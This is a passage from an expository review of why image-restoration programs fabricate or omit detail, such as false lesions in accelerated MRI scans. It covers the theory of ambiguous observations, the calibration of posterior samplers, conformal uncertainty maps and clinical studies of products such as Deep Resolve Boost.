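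The rescaled estimate for bell-curve sources, which multiplies each posterior mean by $\sqrt{2}$, is perfectly realistic in Blau and Michaeli's sense. Its uncertainty is 0.5, the lowest possible in that example, compared with 1.0 for posterior sampling. This weaker kind of realism therefore does not have to add any uncertainty.

The same example shows a problem with the measure. A program that follows a fixed rule returns one output for each observation, and subtracting that output from the source shifts the errors without spreading them. The uncertainty of every such program therefore equals the inherent uncertainty, which is the lowest possible, however bad its answers are. This would be true even of a program that returned the same chest X-ray, with the same tumour, for every patient. Cohen and colleagues treat uncertainty and hallucination as nearly the same thing, but a program with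 low uncertainty can still put a false object in every picture.

Entropy power can also be zero when a lot of information is missing. Shrinking a picture without noise fixes the average of each block of pixels exactly, and one exactly known component makes the entropy power of the whole picture zero. The same happens when the source has only a few possible values, such as a 3 or an 8. Twice zero is zero, so the theorem gives no useful limit in these cases. Cohen and colleagues exclude them by assuming the entropies are finite, which a little noise in the recording usually ensures.

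They tested programs that enlarge images, from early neural networks to diffusion models, and diffusion models that fill in missing parts of pictures. No program combined low uncertainty with high realism. Entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper limit calculated from how the errors in different pixels vary together. That limit is closely related to squared error, so the strong link they found between uncertainty and distortion is unsurprising. A more direct estimate on patches of 9 by 9 pixels gave the same pattern. They did not count false objects, so the experiments support a link between realism and scattered errors but do not show how often those errors take the form of invented objects.

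### Changes that leave no trace

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) starts from the changes to a source that don't affect the forward model's output. Mathematicians call the set of these changes the kernel. If a camera records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, making one pixel brighter by 5 and the other darker by 5 leaves the record unchanged, so that change is in the kernel.

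Suppose two patients' scans are identical except for a small lesion in one, and the lesion is almost entirely in the kernel. The two observations are nearly the same. A program that correctly restores the lesion in the first scan will also draw it in the other, unless a tiny difference in the data sharply changes its output. Gottschling and colleagues call the correct restoration overperformance, because the program has done better on that image than the observation allowed. The false lesion in the other scan is a case of detail transfer.

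The 2025 *SIAM Review* version of *The Troublesome Kernel* proves that a method that overperforms on two or more images can either hallucinate or become unstable. The paper adds that these failures may be encouraged by standard training, which usually rewards a program for reproducing its training images in full, including details that the observations do not contain.

They also prove that hallucinations, if they occur, are not rare. Iagaru and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, summarise the result as a high probability of hallucination when a method is too accurate on particular images. That probability applies only when the method is too accurate in this way, so it does not estimate the share of all scans that contain an invented lesion.

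### Half the diameter of the feasible set

In May 2026 Iagaru and colleagues extended the theory to forward models that need not be linear, as long as they are continuous and the noise is simply added to the result. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of realistic sources, $f$ the forward model before noise, and $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on the size of the noise. The feasible set of an observation $y$ is then

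$$F_y = \{x \in \mathcal{M} : \|y - f(x)\| < \varepsilon\}$$

Its diameter is the greatest distance between any two of its members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter that any observation produces.

No method can keep its worst error below half the kernel size. To see why, take two sources $x$ and $x'$ that could both have produced $y$, and let $z$ be the method's output. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour, so

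$$\|x-x'\| \le \|x-z\| + \|z-x'\|$$

So at least one of the distances on the right is at least half of $\|x-x'\|$. If we code the blurred digit as 0 for a 3 and 1 for an 8, the diameter is 1 and the worst error is at least 0.5. Drawing the disputed strokes at exactly 50% grey achieves that minimum. A method that has to print a clear digit has a worst error of 1, the whole diameter.

This limit also applies to unrealistic outputs, so it does not yet concern fabrication. To address fabrication, Iagaru and colleagues formally define detail transfer. Let $x$ be the true source and $x_{det}$ a detail that it lacks, where $x + x_{det}$ would also be a realistic source. A method hallucinates the detail at size $\eta$ if, for some set of noise patterns, all its outputs lie within $\eta$ of $x + x_{det}$ and its error relative to $x$ is at least $\eta$. It must also return $x + x_{det}$ exactly for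 at least one of those patterns.

Consistency restricts which details a method can invent. If the output $x + x_{det}$ is consistent with $y$, both it and the true source reproduce $y$ to within the noise, and so

$$\|f(x+x_{det})-f(x)\| \le \|f(x+x_{det})-y\| + \|y-f(x)\| \le 2\varepsilon$$

The false detail must be almost invisible in the observation. A consistent method could invent a hairline crack that the camera could not resolve, but not a lorry that would have filled half the frame. For the same reason, a method that is both realistic and consistent cannot invent anything larger than the kernel.

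Such a method must still invent something if it returns a single answer and the feasible set has more than one member. Its answer $z$ is in the feasible set, and by the detour argument some other member $x$ is at least half the diameter away. If $x$ had been the true source, the method could have received the same observation and returned the same $z$, and the difference between $x$ and $z$ would have been a false detail. Iagaru and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers methods returning several reconstructions, as long as these cluster tightly. For any size below half the diameter, the method hallucinates a detail of that size on some possible source.

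The argument applies to any program, however it is designed or trained. Only a smaller feasible set helps, which in practice usually means recording more of the source or recording it with less noise.

### A bad case without a frequency

The theorem guarantees that a bad case exists, but not how often it occurs. A program that always prints "3" turns every 8 into a 3, whether 8s make up 30% of characters or one in a billion. The definition may also involve very few noise patterns, possibly only one. So even if a scanner's software provably must fabricate detail for some possible patient, it may never encounter that patient. Estimating how often fabrication happens requires the posterior, which this theory omits so that its results hold without assumptions about probabilities.

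Someone also has to decide which sources are possible and so belong in $\mathcal{M}$. Adding images to $\mathcal{M}$ can enlarge the feasible sets but never shrink them. If the designers of a medical program include only healthy anatomy, they may conclude that the observation leaves little room for error, even though a rare tumour would have fitted the same data.

The definition is lenient on random methods. A posterior sampler that prints a 3 on some runs and an 8 on others does not formally hallucinate, because its outputs do not all agree on the false digit. Yet 42% of the digits it prints for the smudge are wrong, so someone who keeps one picture may have a false digit. Fixing the program's random numbers in advance makes it a single-answer method, to which the theorem applies in full.

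Realism now has three meanings, and familiar outputs meet some of them but not others.

| Output | Collection looks real (Blau and Michaeli's sense) | Matches the posterior for each observation (Cohen and colleagues) | Each output is a possible source (Iagaru and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey mixture of 3 and 8 | No | No | No |
| Always "3" | No | No | Yes |
| Random draw, 70 to 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
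| Rescaled estimate for bell-curve sources | Yes | No | Yes |

The requirements in the last column are the easiest to meet for a program that returns clear answers, so the theorem of Iagaru and colleagues applies widely. They still have to assume that the outputs are realistic, and they know of no general method that guarantees this.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on the handwritten digits shrunk from 784 numbers to 144. They trained three copies of a neural network to enlarge the digits, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Even the highest level was small compared with the overall strength of the images. But the most similar pairs of shrunken digits were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 was enough to make some pairs hard to tell apart.

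They also removed every 1, 3 and 4 from the training images but still treated those digits as realistic sources. This imitates the common situation in which the training examples do not cover everything the program will be given.

Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, and the researchers found no hallucinations among them. It even restored digits absent from its training data. No two images in the collection shrink to the same 144 numbers, so the kernel size is zero and the theory allows perfect recovery. Reducing 784 pixels to 144 numbers did not force the network to invent detail, because so few arrangements of 784 pixels look like digits.

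At a noise level of 0.3, the network hallucinated on some of the 100 images. At 0.6, it hallucinated on more of them, and the errors were worse. The researchers counted the hallucinations by eye, and some cases were ambiguous.

In one example at the higher noise level, the network turned a 4 into a 9 that was consistent with the observation. The researchers then shrank that 9, added noise in 50 different ways and ran the network on the results. It returned a 9 every time, so it was reliably accurate on that 9. The theory predicts that a network this accurate on the 9 will transfer its details to a 4 with nearly the same observation. Even without the true source, it is therefore possible to look for trouble by checking whether the program is very accurate on an image when another realistic image would give nearly the same observation.

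The increase with noise is weaker evidence, since almost any theory predicts that a program does worse with worse data. The networks at the higher noise levels were also trained without any 4s. Without a comparison network trained on all ten digits, we can't tell how much of the increase came from ambiguity in the observation and how much from a bias toward the digits in the training data. The noise-free result shows only that missing training examples were not enough by themselves to cause the errors.

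### Testing one detail at a time

For real images, computing the diameter of the feasible set is much harder. Iagaru and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm that searches a collection for images that could have produced the same observation, then measures the distance between the two most different ones. With a limited collection, the algorithm can only underestimate the true diameter. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the collection grows, if the collection eventually samples every part of $\mathcal{M}$.

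They applied this to satellite pictures, which a diffusion model enlarged so that each pixel covered 2.5 metres of ground instead of 10. The 179 pairs of pictures were too few to contain two whole scenes with the same observation, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches. For many patches, the model's worst error was close to half the estimated diameter. They infer that the model was producing values near the middle of the feasible set, which made its output less sharp. A model can avoid large inventions this way, but its output may no longer be realistic in the sense the theorem requires.

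Another of their methods tests a particular detail, such as a building in an enlarged picture. The analyst first checks that the picture is consistent with the observation, then swaps in an alternative from another picture, such as an empty field, and removes from this change everything the forward model would have registered. If the altered picture still looks realistic, the observation is not enough to tell whether the building was there. If the change turns into a meaningless blur, a consistent program could not have invented the building in place of the field.

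In one satellite picture, the researchers replaced intact buildings with damaged ones. The altered scene looked realistic and the low-resolution observation hardly changed, so no program could determine from that observation whether the buildings were damaged. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses from another picture, the houses only blurred, because they had left too clear a trace in the low-resolution observation. A program can therefore be reliable about whether houses exist without being reliable about whether they are damaged.

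The test currently works only for a linear forward model that the analyst knows exactly. It also covers only the alternatives someone thinks to try, and a person has to judge whether the altered picture looks real.

### Missing details

In this theory, a false detail can be an omission as well as an addition. If two images in the feasible set differ by a lesion, a program that returns the image with the lesion fabricates it for healthy patients, while one that returns the other image omits it for patients who have one. The distance between the two images is the same in both directions, so the theory predicts both errors and treats them as equally large.

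For example, Iagaru and colleagues added a cyst to a brain scan in a way that barely affected the shortened recording, and the reconstruction did not show the cyst. The program had not invented any structure, so a reader looking only for suspicious additions would have found nothing wrong.

Making a program more cautious about drawing lesions therefore moves errors from healthy patients to ill ones without removing the ambiguity. Which error is worse depends on the consequences, since a false lesion may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a missing one to a delayed diagnosis. Neither the diameter nor the kernel size measures those consequences.

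### Why realistic answers can become unstable

A program can try to avoid always favouring the same member of the feasible set by giving different answers to slightly different observations. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) proves that deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, are forced towards doing this as they become more realistic and consistent.

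They measure stability with the Lipschitz constant $K$, the smallest number for which

$$\|f(y_1)-f(y_2)\| \le K\,\|y_1-y_2\|$$

holds for every pair of observations, where $f$ now stands for the restoration program. If $K$ is 2, a change in the observation can alter the output by at most twice as much. If $K$ is enormous, an invisible change may produce a completely different picture.

Perfect realism and perfect consistency together determine the joint distribution of outputs and observations, by Bayes' rule. It has to be the same as the joint distribution of sources and observations, which means that the program must be a posterior sampler. When the observation leaves any real doubt about the source, a deterministic program cannot be one. It can only come close, and Ohayon and colleagues prove that

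$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two joint distributions. The positive constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ depend on the restoration problem. As $W$ approaches zero, $K$ has to grow without limit. The theorem does not give values for the constants, so it cannot tell a buyer how unstable a particular product is.

The blurred digit shows why this happens. To match the posterior, a deterministic program has to print "3" for about 70% of nearly identical smudges and "8" for the rest. It can base the choice only on tiny differences between the smudges, such as the noise in a few pixels. The noise therefore replaces a random draw, and if it is unrelated to the true digit, the program makes as many mistakes as a random draw would.

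Ohayon and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a single number drawn from a bell curve and observed with noise of the same variance. They trained a small network so that its outputs, paired with the observations, would be indistinguishable from real pairs. The network's output swung up and down as the observation changed, because a function that gives one output per observation can cover the range of possible sources only in this way. When they penalized sensitivity to small changes more strongly, the function became smoother and less realistic. The rescaled estimate is also smooth, but the theorem does not apply to it because it only has to match the overall distribution of sources.

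In tests on well-known image enlargers, the programs whose pairs of input and output came closer to real pairs were also easier to disrupt with small, deliberate changes to the input. Ohayon and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this instability to change an automated decision based on the restored image. They also found that a user can make repeated slight changes to the input to get a range of possible reconstructions from a program that normally gives only one.

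Stability does not protect against fabrication either. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a program's outputs are realistic and barely change under noise, then for some possible source it hallucinates details as large as nearly half the feasible set's diameter. They point out that training a program on slightly altered inputs, a common way to make it more stable, therefore does not protect against hallucination. A stable program that reads a smudged 8 as a 3 will make the same mistake on a fresh copy of the photograph, so getting the same digit again is no evidence that it is right.

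## Whether realism makes fabrication unavoidable

None of the theorems proves the stronger claim that a program whose output looks real has to make things up, though they can seem to imply it. The argument for that claim has the following steps.

1. The observation leaves several realistic sources possible.
2. The output must be one realistic item.
3. One realistic item settles details that the observation leaves open.
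4. Nothing in the output marks which details those are.
5. Therefore some outputs contain false detail without any mark to warn the reader.

Realism does make some fabrication unavoidable when the evidence is ambiguous. If a smudged digit on a number plate could be a 3 or an 8 and the program has to print one clear digit, it will sometimes print the wrong one. Errors are more likely in a whole picture because it contains many uncertain details. If a picture has 20 independent uncertain details and the program has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Nearly two in three such pictures will therefore contain at least one false detail.

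Anyone who wants to escape the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. Each of the four is false in some situations.

### When only one source fits

Premise 1 fails when prior knowledge is both strong and correct. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) cites the classic case, compressive sensing, which can recover an image exactly from a few measurements if the forward model is linear and the image is known to have a suitable structure.

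A toy example shows how a restored image can be perfectly sharp without containing any invented detail. An astronomer knows that a row of a million pixels contains exactly one star on a black sky. The instrument records two numbers: the total brightness, and the sum of each pixel's brightness multiplied by its position. The first number is the star's brightness, and dividing the second by the first gives its position, so the two numbers are enough to recover all million pixels.

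Recording more of the source also helps. If someone photographs the number plate again from another angle, the feasible set includes only the characters that fit both photographs. For example, a 3 and an 8 may both fit the first photograph, while only the 8 fits the second.

Prior knowledge may be wrong for an unusual case. Suppose the row of sky really contains two stars of brightness 1, at positions 10 and 20. The instrument records a total of 2 and a weighted sum of 30, and the astronomer's method produces a single star of brightness 2 at position 15. That star doesn't exist, and the two real stars are missing. Yet the output reproduces both recorded numbers exactly, so comparing it with the observation doesn't reveal the error.

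Bayes' rule has the same weakness. A source with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the camera records. Less extreme priors are safer, but they still favour what is common. If one patient in a thousand has a certain tumour, and the scan data are ten times more probable with the tumour than without it, the posterior probability of the tumour is just under 1%, so a program that returns the most probable picture will always leave the tumour out for such data.

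Burns and Fridovich-Keil count such improbable but serious possibilities among the field's main difficulties. Their examples are a tumour in a scan and a small dog or child in the path of a self-driving car. Premise 1 may well be false for most routine pictures, but people often order a scan or enhance a photograph because they suspect something unusual, and then they have the least reason to assume that the usual prior applies.

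### Judging realism one item at a time

Premise 2 requires less than the realism in Blau and Michaeli's theorem, which compares a program's whole output with the whole collection of real images. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, looks for a score that works on one image or a small batch. Probability is the obvious candidate, but it fails. If a coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is a thousand heads, which nobody would accept as genuine. Theis proposes instead

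$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of the item under the real distribution and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A high score means that the item is unrealistic. A thousand heads score badly because a very short program can print them, whereas a typical sequence of tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Theis calls this score a universal critic. No computer can calculate $K$ in general, so the score is an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

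Any reasonable critic would accept a single "3" in place of the smudge, but a batch of them can be evidence that the characters are not real. Ten real characters of this kind are all 3s only 2.8% of the time. A program that always prints "3" is therefore about 35 times as likely to produce such a run, and each further 3 strengthens the evidence that the run came from the program.

Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, applied this kind of judging to compression. Matching a whole distribution requires the encoder and decoder to share random numbers. Under this standard, they can reach the same limit without making any random choices and still satisfy every critic that a computer could run. This holds as long as the batch does not grow exponentially with the length of the signal. With impractically large batches, the requirement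 is again to match the whole distribution.

Hamdi and colleagues argue that their version is closer to how people see. A person can spot a flaw in a single picture but could not tell the full range of natural photographs from random picks out of a very large fixed set.

Realism therefore requires fewer mistakes when viewers judge each item on its own. A viewer who sees only a few plates can't notice that 8s are missing, so the program can always print the more probable digit and make fewer mistakes than it would by drawing at random. But even if it always prints "3", the program is still supplying a specific detail.

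The word "realistic" allows a broader exception, because it always means realistic for some collection. Theis points out that a handwritten digit from a standard test set is a realistic digit but not a realistic photograph. Among ordinary security camera frames, the original smudge is realistic, and a program could return it unchanged. The program has to invent strokes only if its output must resemble sharp photographs, a requirement set by the people who choose its training pictures.

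This is easier still with text, because premise 3 is often false for it. A character on a real number plate is never 30% an 8, but real transcripts contain the word "inaudible", and real minutes refer to "a five-figure sum". A summary can therefore look entirely authentic without specifying the figure.

### Whether a blurred average is more honest

Another response to premise 2 is to give up realism and return the posterior mean. Unlike a crisp 3 or a crisp 8, the averaged digit has grey strokes that show the reader which parts are uncertain.

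However, blur is a noticeable warning only when the possibilities are about equally likely. If the posterior probability of a tumour is 1%, the average picture is 99% healthy tissue and 1% tumour, and a radiologist will see a clear image of healthy tissue. In medicine, an unlikely possibility like this may matter more than an evenly balanced one.

Omissions can be just as hard to see in practice. In a brain-scan test by Iagaru and colleagues, the network that missed a cyst worked from about an eighth of the usual data. The researchers also added blood vessels to one scan and removed some from another, in ways that hardly affected the recorded data, and the network's picture of each scan barely changed.

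An average can also describe something that cannot exist. *PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests programs on mapping underground material from pressure readings at a few points. Every point in the map has a conductivity of either 12 or 3, and several layouts of connected channels can produce similar readings. Where two equally probable layouts differ, the average is 7.5, a conductivity found nowhere in the ground. This error is harder to notice than grey strokes on a number plate because 7.5 looks like a measurement. An engineer who used the averaged map to predict flow would be using a map that blurs the sharp channels.

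A blurred average is less misleading than a sharp guess when the alternatives are about equally likely and the reader knows that the picture is an average. Otherwise, it can mislead readers without their noticing, just as a fabricated detail can.

### Returning several reconstructions

Premise 3 is about a single item, so a program can avoid it by returning a set of posterior samples. For the smudge, seven of ten samples might show a 3 and the other three an 8. Each plate looks real, and the reader can see from the set that the digit is uncertain.

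If the program samples from the posterior, the share of samples that contain a detail estimates that detail's probability. This works poorly for rare details. If the probability of a tumour is 1%, a set of 20 perfect samples will contain no tumour 82% of the time.

Current programs are also far from perfect samplers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the true posterior could be calculated. The source had 16 numbers, and the programs could not observe two of them, which fell into either of two clusters. Some of the diffusion methods tested missed the less probable cluster, and some crowded their samples into a small part of a cluster. In the number plate example, these programs would return ten 3s for a smudge that could be an 8. Accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, because one reconstruction can be close to the truth by luck even when the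 full set of samples represents the alternatives poorly.

The fault is widespread. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tested three common algorithms on four kinds of problem, and none of the algorithms produced calibrated samples. Yao and colleagues found that changing the settings mostly exchanges one error for another. If an algorithm gives more weight to the observation, its samples fit the data better but tend to be too alike. With less weight, they stay varied, but their average drifts from the correct one.

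Much of the trouble comes from how diffusion programs estimate the fit between a half-finished picture and the observation, which they must do at each step of removing noise. An exact calculation would average over every finished picture that could still emerge, which takes far too long, so programs use an approximation. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that the common approximations are biased in all but trivial cases, and that more computing time does not remove the bias. It also proposes replacements that do improve with more computation.

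Burns and Fridovich-Keil traced the errors through the intermediate steps. Some approximations make the program settle too early on one kind of picture, which gives the alternatives the wrong probabilities. Programs can also return pictures that the observation rules out, even when the true posterior has only one cluster. A set of samples can therefore suggest uncertainty that isn't there, as well as hide real uncertainty.

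Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, measured how far stated probabilities can be from the truth. They tested five methods on sharpening small blurred photographs, with 2,500 trials each. Each method also gave a set of possible images that should contain the true one with a stated probability.

| Method | PSNR (decibels) | "80%" regions containing the truth | "90%" regions | "99%" regions |
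|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical model | 30.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation, which favours smooth areas with sharp edges | 31.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small learned prior | 32.0 | 91.2% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Learned noise-removal network | 33.0 | 89.6% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Diffusion model | 43.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

The diffusion model gave by far the most accurate pictures and nearly the worst probabilities. The regions from the two methods in the middle contained the truth about 90% of the time whatever the stated probability, which is the only reason those methods look well calibrated at 90%. All five methods are now old. The benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 suggest newer diffusion methods still have the problem, though perhaps less severely.

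Even a perfect sampler depends on its prior. If the training scans included no tumours of a certain kind, all 20 samples may show healthy tissue, and their agreement would reflect the training scans rather than the patient. Qiu, Yang and colleagues offer a way to check samples on real problems, where nobody knows the true posterior. Their method compares the samples with the forward model and the learned prior, so it cannot detect a mistake in the prior.

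### Marking the doubtful parts

A program can also return one realistic picture and mark the parts that the observation does not determine, so premise 4 is false. The simplest mark is an uncertainty map, a second picture that is brighter wherever the first is less certain. The program can make one by generating many reconstructions and calculating how much each pixel varies among them. For the smudged digit, the map would be bright at the strokes that an 8 has and a 3 lacks.

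*QUTCC* (2025) includes an encouraging example from a shortened MRI scan. Two methods both drew a feature that was absent from the full scan, and both uncertainty maps showed high uncertainty there. One example cannot establish how often this happens, and a map made from samples that are too alike will show low uncertainty in places where the image may be wrong. A pixel map also shows where the image is uncertain but not what else could be there. *CHEM* (2025) describes a method that attaches uncertainty to wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe edges and textures of different sizes. These are closer than pixels to what a reader would call a detail.

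Conformal prediction turns a rough map of which pixels to trust into one with a guaranteed limit on errors. The designers run the program on calibration images for which they know the truth. They find how strict the threshold for trusting a pixel must be to keep errors in the trusted area below a chosen limit, then apply that threshold to new images.

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, use this procedure to paint the untrusted parts of an enlarged photograph red. Their guarantee is

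$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p\,\in\,\text{trusted area}} D_p\Big] \le \alpha$$

where $D_p$ is the difference between the generated and true images around pixel $p$, and $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. In one version, people marked every place where the two images noticeably differed, so $D_p$ is 1 at those places and 0 elsewhere. The left-hand side is then the probability that the trusted area contains any noticeable difference at all. Adame and colleagues show examples with $\alpha = 0.187$, which allows such a difference in at most 18.7% of images on average.

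The drawback is that the red areas covered much of the picture in the examples, although the program had indeed got those areas wrong. They shrank when Adame and colleagues measured errors on blurred copies of the images, but this method gives less weight to small mistakes, so it would not suit someone who cares about a single character on a plate.

The guarantee holds even if the program's prior is wrong, though a bad prior produces more red. It is still limited by the size of the calibration set, by its coverage being only marginal, and by its assumption of exchangeability. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) lists these limits for a similar method in surgical video.

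The calibration set must be large enough to keep the formula's safety margin within the limit. Adame and colleagues use a margin of $3/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration images. With a limit of 0.1 and fewer than 29 images, the margin alone exceeds the limit, and the whole picture turns red.

Marginal coverage means the guarantee holds on average over all cases. A guarantee of being right for 90% of patients can hold even if the program is wrong for every patient with a disease that affects 5% of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the unusual case that was a problem for premise 1.

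Exchangeability means that the new images have to be like the calibration images, as if someone had shuffled them all together. If a hospital calibrates on adults and then scans a child, the guarantee no longer holds, and there is no limit to the damage a prior learned from adults can do. Calibration can also fail if some of the calibration images were used in training, because they make the program look more accurate than it is. Adame and colleagues prove that this damage is limited. If 200 of 400 calibration images leaked into the training data, the permitted error roughly doubles.

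Conformal methods can also widen a badly calibrated sampler's regions until they contain the truth as often as they should. Thong and colleagues call this useful but point out that it does not improve the underlying model.

Finally, a program can leave the doubtful parts blank. It could print a character only when the posterior probability is at least 95%, and leave the smudge empty. If the probabilities are calibrated, at most 5% of the printed characters are false. But a blank discards information that an investigator could have used to search for cars with a 3 or an 8 in that position, since it doesn't even rule out a 7. The program will also still print a false character when it is confident and wrong.

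### Testing a suspect detail

If the program has marked nothing, a reader who has the observation can still do a basic check of whether the picture is consistent with it. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) gives a statistical version of this check for X-ray scans. It defines a set of images compatible with the measurements and flags any plausible-looking output of a diffusion model outside that set.

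Failing this check is strong evidence against a picture, provided the forward model is right. But a picture that passes may still contain false details, since the invented star at position 15 passed perfectly.

The detail-swapping test that Iagaru and colleagues proposed goes further. Suppose a noiseless scanner records only the average brightness of each pair of neighbouring pixels, and ordinary tissue has a brightness of 50. A reconstruction shows three bright features, and the analyst tries to replace each with a pair of ordinary tissue pixels, both at 50.

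| Pair in the reconstruction | Change needed to reach 50, 50 | Average change, which the scanner would record | Change left after removing it | Pair after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10 | −40, +40 | 0 | −40, +40 | 50, 50 |
| 90, 90 | −40, −40 | −40 | 0, 0 | 90, 90 |
| 90, 50 | −40, 0 | −20 | −20, +20 | 70, 70 |

The bright speck in the top row can be replaced with ordinary tissue without changing the scanner's data, so the data are no evidence for the speck. The patch in the middle row cannot be removed, because every picture consistent with the data has an average of 90 there. In the bottom row, the tissue is certainly brighter than normal, but the data fit either a sharp speck in one pixel or a fainter patch across both pixels.

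Real scans give similar results. When Iagaru and colleagues tried to insert a mass from one patient's brain scan into another's, the part the scanner would have missed looked quite different from the original mass, so a consistent program could not have invented that mass from those data. The cyst the network missed, by contrast, had kept its appearance.

A detail that fails the test may still be real. Failing means only that this picture does not favour the detail over the alternative, so the odds between them are the same as they were without it. For the smudged digit those odds are 70 to 30, and they are only as reliable as the knowledge of number plates they are based on.

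### The choice that remains

Realism alone does not force a program to fabricate. When a recording fits more than one realistic source, the designers have to accept an output that looks unrealistic, several versions of the output, an output with its doubtful parts marked or left blank, or one that is sometimes false without warning. Although the ambiguity comes from the recording, the people who build and use the program are the ones who demand a single sharp, unmarked answer.

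## What tests on reconstructed images have found

Mainly to save time, hospitals already use programs that return one sharp image without marking its doubtful parts. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner collects data in many passes while the patient lies still. If the scanner skips some passes, a neural network can estimate the missing data. In *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, Haller (2025) expects shorter waiting lists and less blurring from movement, and notes that the technique suits almost every kind of MRI scan.

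Reconstruction programs were known to invent detail before they became products. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, entrants reconstructed scans from a fraction of the usual data. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, some entries added false brain structures, and Iagaru and colleagues note that even the highest-ranked entries were affected. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) reproduce one example in which the program drew an extra groove in the surface of the brain, and another, from a different study, in which a reconstruction removed the signs of torn knee cartilage. Companies now sell such programs to hospitals, so there are studies of real patients as well as contest results.

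### New artifacts in images that rated well

Siemens Healthineers sells one of these programs, Deep Resolve Boost. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared it with standard brain scanning in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, and Iagaru and colleagues quote their results. The accelerated images had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases. In 95.7% of sequences (series of images taken with one scanner setting), quality was at least as good as in the standard scan. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, most often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and in 27.3% artifacts were more pronounced.

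If these percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80% of the sequences had a new artifact but were still rated no worse than the standard scan. An overall quality rating is therefore a poor guide to whether an image contains something new and false.

Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. That does not follow from the 84.8% figure alone, because "artifact" also covers bands, streaks and smudges that no radiologist would take for anatomy. Two published examples are closer to fabrication. In both patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better than the standard ones, but contained new marks in the temporal lobes that could pass for disease. Other scans of the same patients, including detailed three-dimensional ones, showed no lesions there.

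### Findings that only the AI image shows

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with hip pain who had two scans, a conventional one lasting 3 minutes 3 seconds and an accelerated one with Deep Resolve Boost lasting 2 minutes 3 seconds. The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur. These features appeared in at least eleven consecutive images, so comparing neighbouring slices would not have exposed them.

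Bosbach and colleagues' interpretation may well be correct, but it depends on treating the conventional scan as the truth. The accelerated scan had finer resolution, with pixels about a quarter of the area. A real but thin defect that the conventional scan had blurred away would have produced the same disagreement. They report no surgery or third scan that could settle the matter.

The same uncertainty affects a result that looks favourable. *Application of deep learning–based image reconstruction in MR imaging* (2022) reports on 30 patients who had both conventional and AI-reconstructed shoulder scans. In 17 cases, a thickened bursa (a fluid-filled cushion in the joint) was visible only in the AI images. Either the program revealed real abnormalities that the conventional scans had missed, or it exaggerated healthy tissue. The readers' judgement does little to settle this, because their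 agreement about the bursa was only 0.155 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.947 for the muscles.

Comparing two conflicting reconstructions of the same patient shows only how they differ. Finding out which is right requires examining the patient another way, by surgery, a biopsy or a better scan.

### Clinical studies with good results

Several studies did not find these problems. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) also tested Deep Resolve. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which in each pair came from the faster scan. The faster scans took half the time and preserved image quality. This result agrees with the quality ratings in the study by Hakim and colleagues, so it does not contradict their count of artifacts.

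A breast-imaging study is a more direct counterexample. Caroline Wilpert and her team scanned 140 women with and without AI reconstruction, according to the RSNA Daily Bulletin (2023). The AI scans took 59% less time, and the team found no additional artifacts. How often artifacts appear may depend on the body part, the software and how much data the scanner skips, in which case no single rate will describe all AI reconstruction.

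Detecting disease matters more to patients than how the image looks. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) studied 47 patients with three independent readers. A program that also sharpens the image improved the detection of tumours that had spread to the brain, compared with an ordinary deep-learning reconstruction. The result does not show how either AI method compares with a full conventional scan.

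*Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* (2026) compared AI and conventional images of the eye sockets of 25 patients. The AI images were sharper, with steeper, narrower edges, but the two readers' confidence in detecting lesions did not differ significantly between the methods. The more experienced reader preferred the conventional images for seeing the inside of tissues.

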